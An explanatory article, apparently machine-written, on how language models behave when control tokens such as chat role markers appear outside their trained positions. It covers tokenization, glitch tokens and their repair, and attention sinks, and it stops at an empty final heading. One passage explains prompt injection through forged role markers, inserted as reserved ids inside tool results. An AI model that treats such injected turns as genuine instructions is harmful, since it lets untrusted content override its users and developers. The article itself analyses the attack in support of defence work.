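# How language models behave when control tokens appear outside their trained positions

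## What control tokens are and where models learn to expect them

Control tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that mark structure and carry no content of their own. One opens a speaker's turn in a conversation, another closes it, and another separates documents. Chat models depend on these tokens because they predict what comes next from a single sequence, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's question and a fetched web page. Control tokens are the only explicit sign of where each part begins and ends. Developers train models on text where these tokens appear in a few regular positions. How a model behaves when a token appears elsewhere or is missing matters for ordinary software bugs as well as for security.

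### Tokens, ids and input vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each one with a number called its token id. *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which the tokenizer splits into "token" and "ization". A space before the word counts as part of the first piece. In English, a token covers three or four characters on average.

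The model has a table $E$ with one row for each token id. Each row is a list of numbers learned in training, called the token's input vector or embedding. For a sequence of ids $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the network receives the rows $E[x_1], \dots, E[x_n]$ in order and no other information about the text. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position use information from all earlier positions, but not later ones.

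Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary tokens, numbered from zero. The control tokens come next, with 151643 marking the end of a document, 151644 opening a turn and 151645 closing one. Each also has a written name, but Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the early model Qwen-7B, describes these names as "only meant for ease of reference". Token 151644 has no built-in connection with the characters in its name. Its effect on the model's behaviour comes from where it appeared during training.

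### From a list of messages to one sequence

An application sends the server a list of messages, each labelled with a role. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the three traditional roles: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's messages and assistant for the model's replies. Newer models add text from tools and the model's own written reasoning. A chat template turns the list into one sequence. The template Lambert prints is mostly a loop that writes, for each message, a marker that opens the turn, the role's name, a line break, the message, a marker that closes the turn and another line break. This format derives from ChatML, OpenAI's early attempt at a standard, and Qwen also uses it.

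Take a conversation in which the user writes "Hello assistant" and the model replies "Hello user". Qwen's page for the model Qwen3-8B on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, carries a discussion that prints the ids for exactly this exchange. There are fourteen:

| Position | Id | What it stands for | Kind | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151644 | opens a turn | reserved | template |
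| 2 | 872 | "user" | ordinary | template |
| 3 | 198 | line break | ordinary | template |
| 4 | 9707 | "Hello" | ordinary | message |
| 5 | 17847 | " assistant" | ordinary | message |
| 6 | 151645 | closes a turn | reserved | template |
| 7 | 198 | line break | ordinary | template |
| 8 | 151644 | opens a turn | reserved | template |
| 9 | 77091 | "assistant" | ordinary | template |
| 10 | 198 | line break | ordinary | template |
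| 11 | 9707 | "Hello" | ordinary | message |
| 12 | 1196 | " user" | ordinary | message |
| 13 | 151645 | closes a turn | reserved | template |
| 14 | 198 | line break | ordinary | template |

Only four of the fourteen ids came from the messages. Of the ten that the template added, six are ordinary tokens that could occur in any text. The same reserved id opens both turns, so only the role name, a plain English word, distinguishes the user's turn from the assistant's. The role name "user" has a different id from the "user" in the reply only because a space precedes the latter. A role marker in this format is therefore a reserved id plus an ordinary word, and an experiment that alters "the marker" could be changing either or both.

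To get a further reply, the server adds the next user message, then the opening marker, role name and line break that begin an assistant turn. The model continues from there, and the serving software stops when the model produces token 151645.

Model families mark roles differently. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts a pair of markers around the user's messages, and the other starts each turn with a marker for its speaker. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which moves the same text between roles, also notes that each family marks a given role with its own token sequence. Some models have no reserved role markers. The DeepSeek-7B-Chat template shown in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), for example, just writes "User" and "Assistant", each with a colon. Nor does every role have its own turn, since Qwen3's template puts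 tool results inside a user turn, between tags. A finding about one family's markers may well not apply to another's.

Small details of the template also matter. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a pair of coding models, warns that a model can degrade significantly if its deployed template differs from the one used in reinforcement learning by a missing line break or a trailing space.

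### When each kind of token gets its training

Ordinary tokens get most of their training in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Most role markers do not appear in that text. Lambert describes a pretrained model as knowing only a few control tokens, for the beginning of a sequence, its end, and padding. Qwen's guide likewise states that Qwen's base models "do not know the predefined chat template". Models learn the role markers in later stages, when developers train them on conversations.

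Sometimes the markers do not exist until then. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that gives a base model a chat template, adding the new tokens to its vocabulary and enlarging the table of input vectors to fit. By default it rounds the table up to a multiple of 64 rows, so a few rows may not correspond to any token. The Laguna developers reserved rows for their markers from the start, filled them with random numbers and left them unchanged until mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This worked for the smaller model, but in the larger one the mismatch between the random rows and the trained ones made training unstable. The developers fixed this by starting each marker's row at the average of the input vectors of the subwords that spell its name. Then, for 100 steps, they trained only the table of input vectors and the output layer, which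 produces the probabilities for the next token, so that the new markers could adapt before the rest of the network changed.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a small experiment on introducing the markers before fine-tuning. The developers trained a base model on conversations during mid-training, once with reserved markers and once without. The model trained with the markers kept emitting them when it answered test questions, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0, compared with 49.43 without them. A version that kept the template but wrote the markers in ordinary text scored 46.02, so the layout of a conversation was not the cause. Most of the loss came from stray markers that disrupted the automatic reading of answers, and the model's arithmetic ability had hardly declined. But the developers did not want a base model that emits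 chat markers, so they kept the markers out until fine-tuning.

This order is common but not universal. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose chat separator was a dedicated token that already appeared throughout its pretraining data, including in question-and-answer text. Some reserved tokens get no training at any stage. Qwen-7B, for example, came with 205 spare control tokens for other developers to use. Until someone trains the model on text that contains them, their input vectors have no learned meaning. Untrained tokens like these are one source of glitch tokens, which make a model fail at tasks as simple as repeating them.

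Even in the later stages, a model gets a different kind of training on the markers in a prompt than on those in a reply. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. In fine-tuning on conversations, developers usually count only the assistant's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a reply and 0 otherwise. Lambert explains that the model should learn to answer and does not need to predict what users will ask. In a long conversation, some developers set $m_t$ to 1 for the tokens in every assistant turn, and others do so only for those in the last one.

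One contributor proposed a version of the template on the Qwen3-8B page. In the fourteen-token example, it sets $m_t$ to 1 only for positions 11 to 14, which hold the words of the reply, the marker that closes it and the final line break. The Qwen team declined to adopt it, saying that the right choice depends on the stage and purpose of training; some training setups keep the user's tokens in the loss. The example therefore shows a typical choice but is little evidence of how Qwen trained the model.

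A marker with $m_t = 0$ still receives training indirectly. When the model predicts "Hello" at position 11, attention draws on the opening marker at position 1, so the numbers in row 151644 affect that prediction. Training adjusts every number that affected a counted prediction, including those in that row. The model therefore learns to use the opening marker as input but gets little or no practice producing it. The closing marker gets both kinds of training because every reply has to end with one.

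### One string, two encodings

The reserved ids discussed so far come from the template. A message can also contain the written name of a control token, as a programming tutorial might, and the tokenizer can encode that name in two ways.

Qwen's tokenization note gives the example of a line of code that prints the name of the end-of-document marker. Encoded as ordinary text, the line becomes eight ids: 1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91, 82598. If the tokenizer converts the names of control tokens into the tokens themselves, the line becomes four ids: 1350, 445, 151643, 899. The model then receives the marker itself (151643) instead of code that mentions it. The note calls the eight-id encoding correct, and Qwen's tokenizer used to produce it by default. The team switched the default to the four-id encoding because that was the practice in the community, "albeit unsafe". A developer can switch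 it back with one setting, or have the tokenizer raise an error whenever a control token's name appears in the text.

In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relays a complaint about this convention from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The comparison fits the encoding, but a database always executes a command it receives, while the extent to which a model acts on a control token has to be tested.

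In Qwen3, the twelve characters of the turn-opening marker can reach the model as one reserved id or as six subwords, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. Both decode to the same text, so the request and the audit log look identical. Whoever runs the server chooses the encoding, while a person who writes a web page controls its characters but not the ids. vLLM, a widely used serving program, encodes a marker's name inside a tool result as the reserved id, while an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers encodes it as subwords. Researchers can therefore hold the text fixed and change only the ids. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, that change alone had a large effect on most of the model families they tried. They could run the experiment only on models whose token input they controlled, because an interface that accepts only strings gives users no way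 to choose between the encodings.

They measured prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from a trusted one. In the direct form, a user's message overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the instruction is in something the model reads while it works, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output. An ordinary sentence can be enough for either form, without any control tokens. A forged marker is a role marker put inside content by someone without the right to that role. Adding one is one way to make the injected text look as if it came from a more trusted source.

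### Four kinds of failure

People discuss several different problems under the heading of special tokens, and the remedies for them have little in common.

Some tokens, such as Qwen-7B's spare entries, have had hardly any training anywhere. They have no trained position, so moving them within the sequence would not help.

Even when nobody is trying to deceive the model, a well-trained marker may be missing, doubled or produced at the wrong moment. Hugging Face warns about the first two errors, which occur in the input. Some tokenizers add start and end tokens to a sequence that already has them from the template. If the server leaves out the opening of the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the model produced a marker at the wrong moment.

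A control token can appear inside a message's content, as when the server encodes the marker in the pasted line of code with the reserved id. This is the real control token in the wrong context, since no role name follows it and the text on both sides belongs to the same message.

Text in a tool result can also imitate a complete turn, with its markers and role name in the usual order. Each token then appears where it would have in training, so a check for misplaced tokens could find nothing wrong. The turn is unauthorised because of who supplied it. The serving software has a record of the source, but the sequence of token ids that reaches the model does not include it.

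Researchers have proposed three explanations for how models behave when control tokens appear outside their trained positions. The first is that the failures come from too little training on the token concerned. The second is that training attaches authority to a token's input vector, so the token has its effect wherever it appears. The third is that models infer who is speaking largely from the style and position of the text, so the token has less influence than its designers intended.

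## The case that failures come from too little training on a token

A token's input vector starts as random numbers, and in most models training updates it only when the token appears in the text. If the token almost never appears, the vector stays more or less random and the rest of the network never learns to use it. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) defines undertrained tokens as those so infrequent in the pretraining text that they receive too few updates, and notes that developers seldom identify them.

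According to this explanation, control tokens cause failures because the model has had too little training on them, so more training should fix the problem. Much evidence supports this for ordinary tokens, some of it causal, but there is much less evidence for control tokens, and some of it contradicts the explanation.

### A Reddit username with its own token

The phenomenon became widely known in early 2023. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were sorting the 50,257 tokens of OpenAI's GPT-2 into clusters with similar input vectors, and the same strange strings kept appearing near the centres of the clusters. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these strings, "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An early GPT-3 model responded to other strings on their list with evasions, wrong spellings and sometimes insults.

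In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) showed three models with public weights three examples of a string being copied exactly, then gave them a fourth string to copy. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, copied all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the anomalous tokens and the largest copied 43, though both copied at least 82 of the 100 strings in each of the other two sets. The models copied the nonsense strings easily, and these reach the model as several short, common tokens, so an unfamiliar string is not an obstacle in itself.

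The likely cause is how developers build a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual method, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. Each joined piece becomes a token. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a regular on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. If the sample contained enough of those comments, the name would be frequent enough to become a single token. OpenAI then trained the models on different, more carefully selected text, where the name hardly occurred. The tokenizer still produced the token's id, but the models had learned almost nothing about it.

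Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vectors of these tokens had stayed close to their starting values, but they had no reliable way to tell which vectors had done so. The anomalous tokens lay nearest the centre of all the input vectors in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but about as far from it as possible in the largest GPT-2.

### Finding undertrained tokens in the weights

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) developed a better test, which later studies still use. It relies on the output layer, which has its own table $W$ with one row per token. The model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's row with the model's internal state. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. If a token never occurs, training only lowers its score, and it moves the rows of all such tokens in much the same direction.

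To find that direction, Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of $n$ ids that they know to be unused, such as placeholder entries, and average their rows:

$$u = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r \in R} W_r$$

They then compute the cosine distance between this average and the row of every token $i$:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot u}{\|W_i\| \, \|u\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the row points in the same direction as the average unused row, and 1 if the two are at right angles. The smaller the distance, the more likely the token is to be undertrained.

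Land and Bartolo use $C_i$ for models that share one table between input and output. For models with separate tables, they use a simpler measure, the length of the token's row in the input table, $\|E[i]\|$. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the numbers in a model slightly at each training step. Training on text that contains a token offsets this shrinkage in its row, but an unused token's row shrinks towards zero.

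Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so the last step is to prompt the model. Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens whose scores most suggest undertraining and put each one in repetitive text that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They count a token as undertrained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

Land and Bartolo could check the measures against actual training counts for the open model OLMo v1.7, because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. The measures tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude, not just for the rare tokens they were designed to find. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompting step on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed, of which 175 were already on the shortlist of 993.

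Land and Bartolo's survey of other models also supports the explanation that undertrained tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same collection of text, and the model had 10 confirmed undertrained tokens. OLMo v1.7 reused that tokenizer with different training data and had 178. GPT-2's tokenizer shows the same pattern. One GPT-2 model had 49 undertrained tokens and a larger one had 67, while GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which reused the tokenizer, had 200 and 103. These models differ in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. Still, Land and Bartolo name the mismatch as the most salient factor apart from vocabulary size.

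Matching the data does not remove the problem, though. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) built two tokenizers from the same corpus and trained a one-billion-parameter model with each. The first 90% of the two vocabularies was the same. For the rest, one tokenizer kept joining pieces of words, while the other joined whole words into common phrases. Using Land and Bartolo's distance, Rana and colleagues found far fewer undertrained tokens with the phrases. BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so the last entries it adds are rare, and some of them are used only to build a longer token.

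### How many tokens fail in current models

Glitch tokens are still found in models much newer than those in the early studies, although ChatGPT appeared to handle the original strings normally within weeks of the discovery. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also gives its own example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which is a single token. When asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When a space after "fort" split the name into two ordinary tokens, the model described the library. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model with 685 billion parameters, which repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and gave the length of the nine-letter "Kapunoang" as 3.

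Tang and colleagues counted such tokens by testing the whole vocabulary of ten open models. Each model had to do three tasks from GlitchQuiz, an earlier project with some of the same authors: repeat the token exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B.

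Land and Bartolo usually found between 0.1% and 1%. Vocabularies have not become a great deal worse since 2024; the difference is mostly one of definition. Tang and colleagues show part of this themselves by recounting under narrower rules:

| A token counts if it fails | Tokens in all ten models | Mean share that GlitchPatch repairs |
|---|---|---|
| repeating | 146,079 | 82.24% |
| repeating or spelling | 207,604 | 83.97% |
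| repeating, spelling or counting | 265,098 | 85.10% |

On repetition alone, the share falls to between 6.8% and 9.6% of each vocabulary, still far above the earlier figure. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from how strict the tests are. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 undertrained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Fan and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model to repeat each of 31,771 tokens and counted 4,743 failures. Fan and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a single prompt as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed a token only if the right answer was nearly impossible in every prompt.

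A model can fail a prompt about a token for reasons other than too little training on it. Rumbelow and Watkins set aside 241 of their 374 suspects as "merely confused". One was "ignty", which appears in the training data in every "sovereignty" but hardly ever alone, so its vector may be well trained. Spelling and counting are also difficult because the model receives only a token's id and has to learn from other text which letters it stands for. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures cannot come from a general weakness at counting. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish whether the tokens that fail are rare.

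Model size also matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a tokenizer, but on the three tests the 8B model has 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70B model has 15,878. A rate of 12% or 19% is therefore best taken as the share of tokens that a given model handles badly, for whatever reason. Severely undertrained tokens are probably a small part of that share.

GlitchMiner, another detection method, tries to avoid testing every token, which is slow for a large vocabulary. According to Fan and colleagues, a glitch token makes the model less certain of its next output, and the method follows the gradient of that uncertainty to likely candidates. GlitchMiner also identifies tokens by their effect, without showing what causes that effect.

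A search for short input vectors can also miss tokens that a model cannot handle. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss in 2025, and GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer. GPT-oss has a cluster of very short input vectors, as expected for unused tokens. But its vocabulary also contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, and some of these have unusually long vectors. GPT-5 translates some of the phrases with long vectors correctly every time, but it never translates others correctly.

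### What repairs show about the cause

Correlations between rarity and failure leave some doubt about the cause. Repairs are better evidence because they change only one thing.

The most direct repair is to change the suspect vector. GlitchEdit does this by mixing a glitch token's input vector with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens. In Tang and colleagues' tests, this change to one row of the table per token fixed 58.39% of glitch tokens on average. (In models with one table for input and output, the edit also changes how the model scores that token.) Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner leaves the vector as it is and adds small trained branches to the later layers, which switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token. It repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens in their own tests and 70.73% in Tang and colleagues'. Some of the difference may be because Fan and colleagues trained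 the branches on the same kind of question they had used to find the tokens.

GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and avoids the suspect vector by encoding the same text as different tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the BPE rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. This fixed 36.82% of glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many normal tokens that the total number of glitch tokens went up. For example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits the whole word into three tokens, and the model then fails on it.

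The proposed solution, local retokenization, leaves the tokenizer's rules unchanged. After the tokenizer encodes the text as usual, the software looks up each token id in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any match with a sequence of normal tokens for exactly the same characters. "Infrastructure" stays whole because its id is not in the table.

The work lies in filling the table. For a glitch token $g$, the program considers sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes and picks out the eight most promising. It puts each of these, $p$, into twelve test prompts and computes a score:

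$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa \, \frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda \, \frac{\Delta}{B}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, and $m_+$ is the number the glitch token passed. $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number the glitch token failed and the replacement passes, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number the glitch token passed and the replacement fails. $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens, with a limit $B$ of 8. Tang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.02 and $\kappa$ to 2, so each new failure counts at least twice as much as each fix. They use separate sets of prompts to screen the candidates beforehand and to check the winner afterwards. If the winner fails that check, they keep the original token.

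Across the ten models, this repaired 80.50% to 91.04% of glitch tokens (mean 85.10%) and cut the mean glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because the method never changes normal ids. The repair also helped beyond the test questions, raising mean accuracy in five models from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions about names, exact copying and code identifiers that contained glitch tokens. The models also became slightly better at predicting the text after a repaired token.

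The characters and the model are the same before and after the repair, so the fault must depend on which token ids represent the text. This fits undertraining very well but does not establish it, because Tang and colleagues had no training counts for the repaired tokens, and a token can cause problems for reasons other than rarity.

### Control tokens with little or no training

Almost all of this evidence concerns pieces of ordinary text. Fan and colleagues filtered out control tokens before testing, and GlitchPatch always leaves them in place. It could hardly replace them, because the subwords that spell a control token's name only mention the marker, whereas ordinary text can be encoded as several different token sequences.

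Many vocabularies contain control tokens that received no training. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 of them in AI21's Jamba model, where the only special token with any training was the one that starts a sequence. Developers mostly include these tokens on purpose, as Qwen's did, and the model never receives them in ordinary use. But models can still output them. When Land and Bartolo tested one of Mistral's large models through its public interface, it occasionally answered with a reserved control token.

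A model may also have been trained on a control token that its official training format leaves out, because the token can appear in training data where no developer meant to put it. Land and Bartolo report that tokens they expected to be untrained, such as the one some older models use to hide a word, often show signs of training. They suspect that guides and code about language models mention these tokens by name, and that the tokenizer turned the names into the actual control tokens. Qwen's four-id encoding of a line of code would have this effect on training data.

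The clearest case of harm from untrained role markers is the instability in the larger Laguna model. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* reports sudden jumps in the size of the training updates and "dead experts", parts of the network that stop doing any work. After the developers gave the rows of weights for these markers better starting values and a short warm-up, training was at its most stable, and from the start the model made the fewest formatting errors in its tool calls.

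The case partly supports the explanation. The trouble came from rows that did not match the rest of the table, and it went away when the developers corrected them. But the smaller model, with 33 billion parameters to the larger one's 226 billion, started from equally untrained rows and learned the markers without difficulty. The developers also report on the new starting values and the warm-up together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Finally, the failures happened during training, so they show that a model can have trouble learning a marker, but not how a finished model reacts to one in the wrong place.

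Rana and colleagues' work suggests that giving new rows a usable start takes fairly little compute. They replaced the whole tokenizer of a small Llama model and started each new token's row at the average of the old rows for that token's pieces, as the Laguna developers did for their markers. Then they trained only the input and output tables, on 40 billion tokens. The resulting model scored about as well as the original. Both averaged 0.34 on English tests, and on tests in Indian languages the new model averaged 0.57 against the original's 0.58.

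*anomalous tokens in deepseek v3 and r1*, a post online by January 2025, reports a test of DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary. Its author removed broken characters and most Chinese text, then asked the model twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 tokens. Many of the tokens it failed to repeat were fragments or rare words from Philippine languages. A few words seemed to have no meaning to the model. The author called these "blank slates" and guessed that they had hardly appeared in training. One was "Kapunoang", the token whose letters DeepSeek-V3-0324 miscounted in Fan and colleagues' work.

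Several control tokens also looked untrained, including the ones that begin and end a sequence. The author supposed that they were undertrained like the rare words, but that seems unlikely, because a token that ends a sequence is one of the most common in training. It looks empty because it stands for no words, so a model that has learned its use well would have nothing to repeat. A token can therefore look untrained after either no training or a great deal of it.

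The tokens that open and close DeepSeek's written reasoning fit the undertraining explanation even less well. They caused odd behavior only in R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, while V3 handled the closing token like normal text. R1 uses these tokens in every answer, so if undertraining were the cause, V3 should have had more trouble than R1. When the author had V3 identify the closing token first and then switched to R1, R1 went into a loop, repeatedly trying to end reasoning that had already ended. The author used DeepSeek's public services, where outsiders can't see whether a typed marker reaches the model as its reserved id or as subwords, so the two models may have received different input. But if R1 did receive the real token, its trouble came from having learned what the token does.

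### Failures that more training would not prevent

GlitchPatch itself contains evidence that tokens can fail in combination when each is sound alone. Every piece that it uses as a replacement has passed all three tests. If undertrained vectors were the only problem, any sequence of such pieces should do. In practice, the choice of sequence matters a good deal. To pick its eight candidates, the program ranks sequences by an estimate of how likely they are to fail:

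$$J(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat f(v_j) + \eta \sum_{j=2}^{k} \hat f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + \lambda_r \Delta$$

The first sum adds up the failure rates of the pieces $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in a few extra prompts, and the second does the same for neighbouring pairs. The last term penalises length. When Tang and colleagues left out the pairs, the repair rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%. Splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes repaired only 48% to 54% of them in the three models they tested, even with no limit on length.

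Jang and colleagues made the point more directly in 2025 with "improbable bigrams", pairs of tokens that hardly ever occur together in real text. They built the pairs from tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes and depend on the next token to complete it. The pairs often made models hallucinate, even though each token had had enough training individually. The same phrases caused far fewer hallucinations when tokenized differently.

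Unfamiliar combinations do not always cause failure, either. Zheng and colleagues, whose work Tang and colleagues built on in the same year, found that models can handle text divided in ways that their tokenizers would never produce. A model that has always received a common word as one token can often still use the word when it is split into several tokens. Whether a new arrangement of known tokens does harm therefore depends on the arrangement, not only on how often each token occurred in training.

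Heavy training on a control token can itself produce behaviour that looks like a defect. Jamba's start token had clearly been in the training data, yet the highest probability the model gave it in Land and Bartolo's prompts was about one in a hundred million. Judged by that probability alone, it would seem to be one of the most undertrained tokens in the vocabulary. But a start token never follows other text, so a model that has learned this will never predict it. Land and Bartolo list this imbalance between input and output among the limits of their method. The imbalance is an extreme version of the difference between markers a model only receives and markers it has to produce.

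The Olmo 3 experiment is the plainest counterexample, because there the stray markers in the base model's answers came from practice with the markers.

One could still defend the explanation by applying it to positions. The token that opens a turn may have occurred millions of times in training but never in the middle of a sentence, so the model has had no training on it there. But this is true of every token outside its trained positions, more or less by definition, so the explanation predicts very little. It gives no basis for predicting whether the model will ignore the token, break down, or begin a new turn as if the token were genuine.

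## When chat markers are missing, doubled or produced at the wrong moment

When an ordinary bug affects a well-trained marker, the damage ranges from a barely measurable loss of accuracy to a model that never stops writing. The severity depends largely on what the model's training sequences looked like.

### The start token and the attention sink

Many models expect a start token before everything else. It is the same in every sequence, so it carries no information about the text. Yet in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, almost 80% of the attention goes to it, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

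The reason lies in how attention works. Each layer has many attention heads, and at position $i$ each head computes a weighted average over the positions up to $i$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector, the information that position $j$ supplies. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ must add up to 1, so a head can't turn itself off by setting them all to zero. It can still add almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B reacts strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token.

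Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep information from mixing too much between tokens. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare, the change spread much further through Gemma's internal states without the start token than with it.

However, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that a sink forms on whatever token comes first, even if it is not a start token. The first position differs from all others because it can attend only to itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama models use this difference. Within two layers, the models turn the first position's internal state into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input, and heads in later layers use it as their sink.

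### When removing the start token does harm

Whether a model relies on the token or on the position depends on its training. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so a sequence can begin in the middle of a document. Barbero and colleagues trained small models, of about 120 million parameters, that differed in where the start token appeared and in whether attention could cross from one document to the next. They then measured the loss on new text with and without the token in front:

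| Start token in training | Attention crosses documents | Loss with token | Loss without token |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, only a marker between documents | yes | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| always first in the sequence | yes | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| at the start of each document | no | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| always first in the sequence | no | 2.67 | 7.78 |

For the model without a start token, the token in front was the marker between documents. A loss of 2.69 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 15, as a geometric average. At a loss of 7.56, the probability is about 1 in 1,900, so the model is practically useless. In both models that had always had the token in first position, removing it also removed the attention sink.

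The third model is the most informative because it was trained with a start token before every document and still lost almost nothing without it. This is probably because some of its training sequences began mid-document, with an ordinary word as the first token, and those were apparently enough for it to learn to work without the marker.

Full-size models can also work without a start token. Peng and colleagues removed it from several base models and measured the loss on passages of up to 64 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79, and its sink was back at nearly full strength by the third layer. Mistral-7B lost its sink almost completely, yet its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. So losing the sink is not what ruins a model, at least on short passages. Blending gets worse as text gets longer, so the harm to Mistral might appear at the lengths Barbero and colleagues tested,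 512 to 2,048 tokens.

A strong attention sink may not be best for a finished model. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes changing the start token's internal state at a single layer. This change moves attention from that token to the words of the prompt, and it improved performance across model families.

### Doubled tokens and long repetitions

A second start token, which appears when the template and the tokenizer each add one, does little direct harm. In Peng and colleagues' tests, two copies raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.66 to 2.68, a smaller increase than removing the token caused. The loss rose a little with each further copy, reaching 2.93 with eight. The loss of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B rose more, from 3.22 to 3.92.

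An extra control token can disrupt the software around a model more than the model itself. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports such a bug in the original code of Attention Tracker, a tool that uses a model's attention to look for prompt injection. The extra token moved everything after it by one place, so the tool measured attention over the wrong stretches of text. The bug affected common models, including Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2.

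A long run of one ordinary word can trigger a model's start-of-sequence mechanism even when no control token is present. Researchers had known since 2023 that models asked to repeat a word many times sometimes drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this to the attention sink, the disproportionate attention that models give to the first token.

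Suppose that $k$ other tokens come first, followed by $n$ copies of one token. In the first layer, all the copies have the same value vector $v$. If the last copy gives a total weight $w$ to the earlier tokens, whose weighted average is $p$, the head's output is

$$z = (1-w)\,v + w\,p, \qquad w \le \frac{k}{k + n e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible gap between two attention scores. As $n$ grows, $w$ goes to zero and the output approaches $v$. But $v$ is also what the head would output if the token stood alone at the start of a sequence. Information about position does not help, because in these models it affects only the scores and not the value vectors.

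Later layers then treat the repeated words as sinks. Yona and colleagues needed about 450 repeats to cause this in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In LLaMA-2 they found two neurons that produce the oversized internal state for both the start token and the repeated words. When they held such a neuron at its ordinary value everywhere after the first position, the models went back to repeating the word, and scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points. This does not explain why some words, such as "dust", did not create sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they were repeated.

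### Models that never learn to stop

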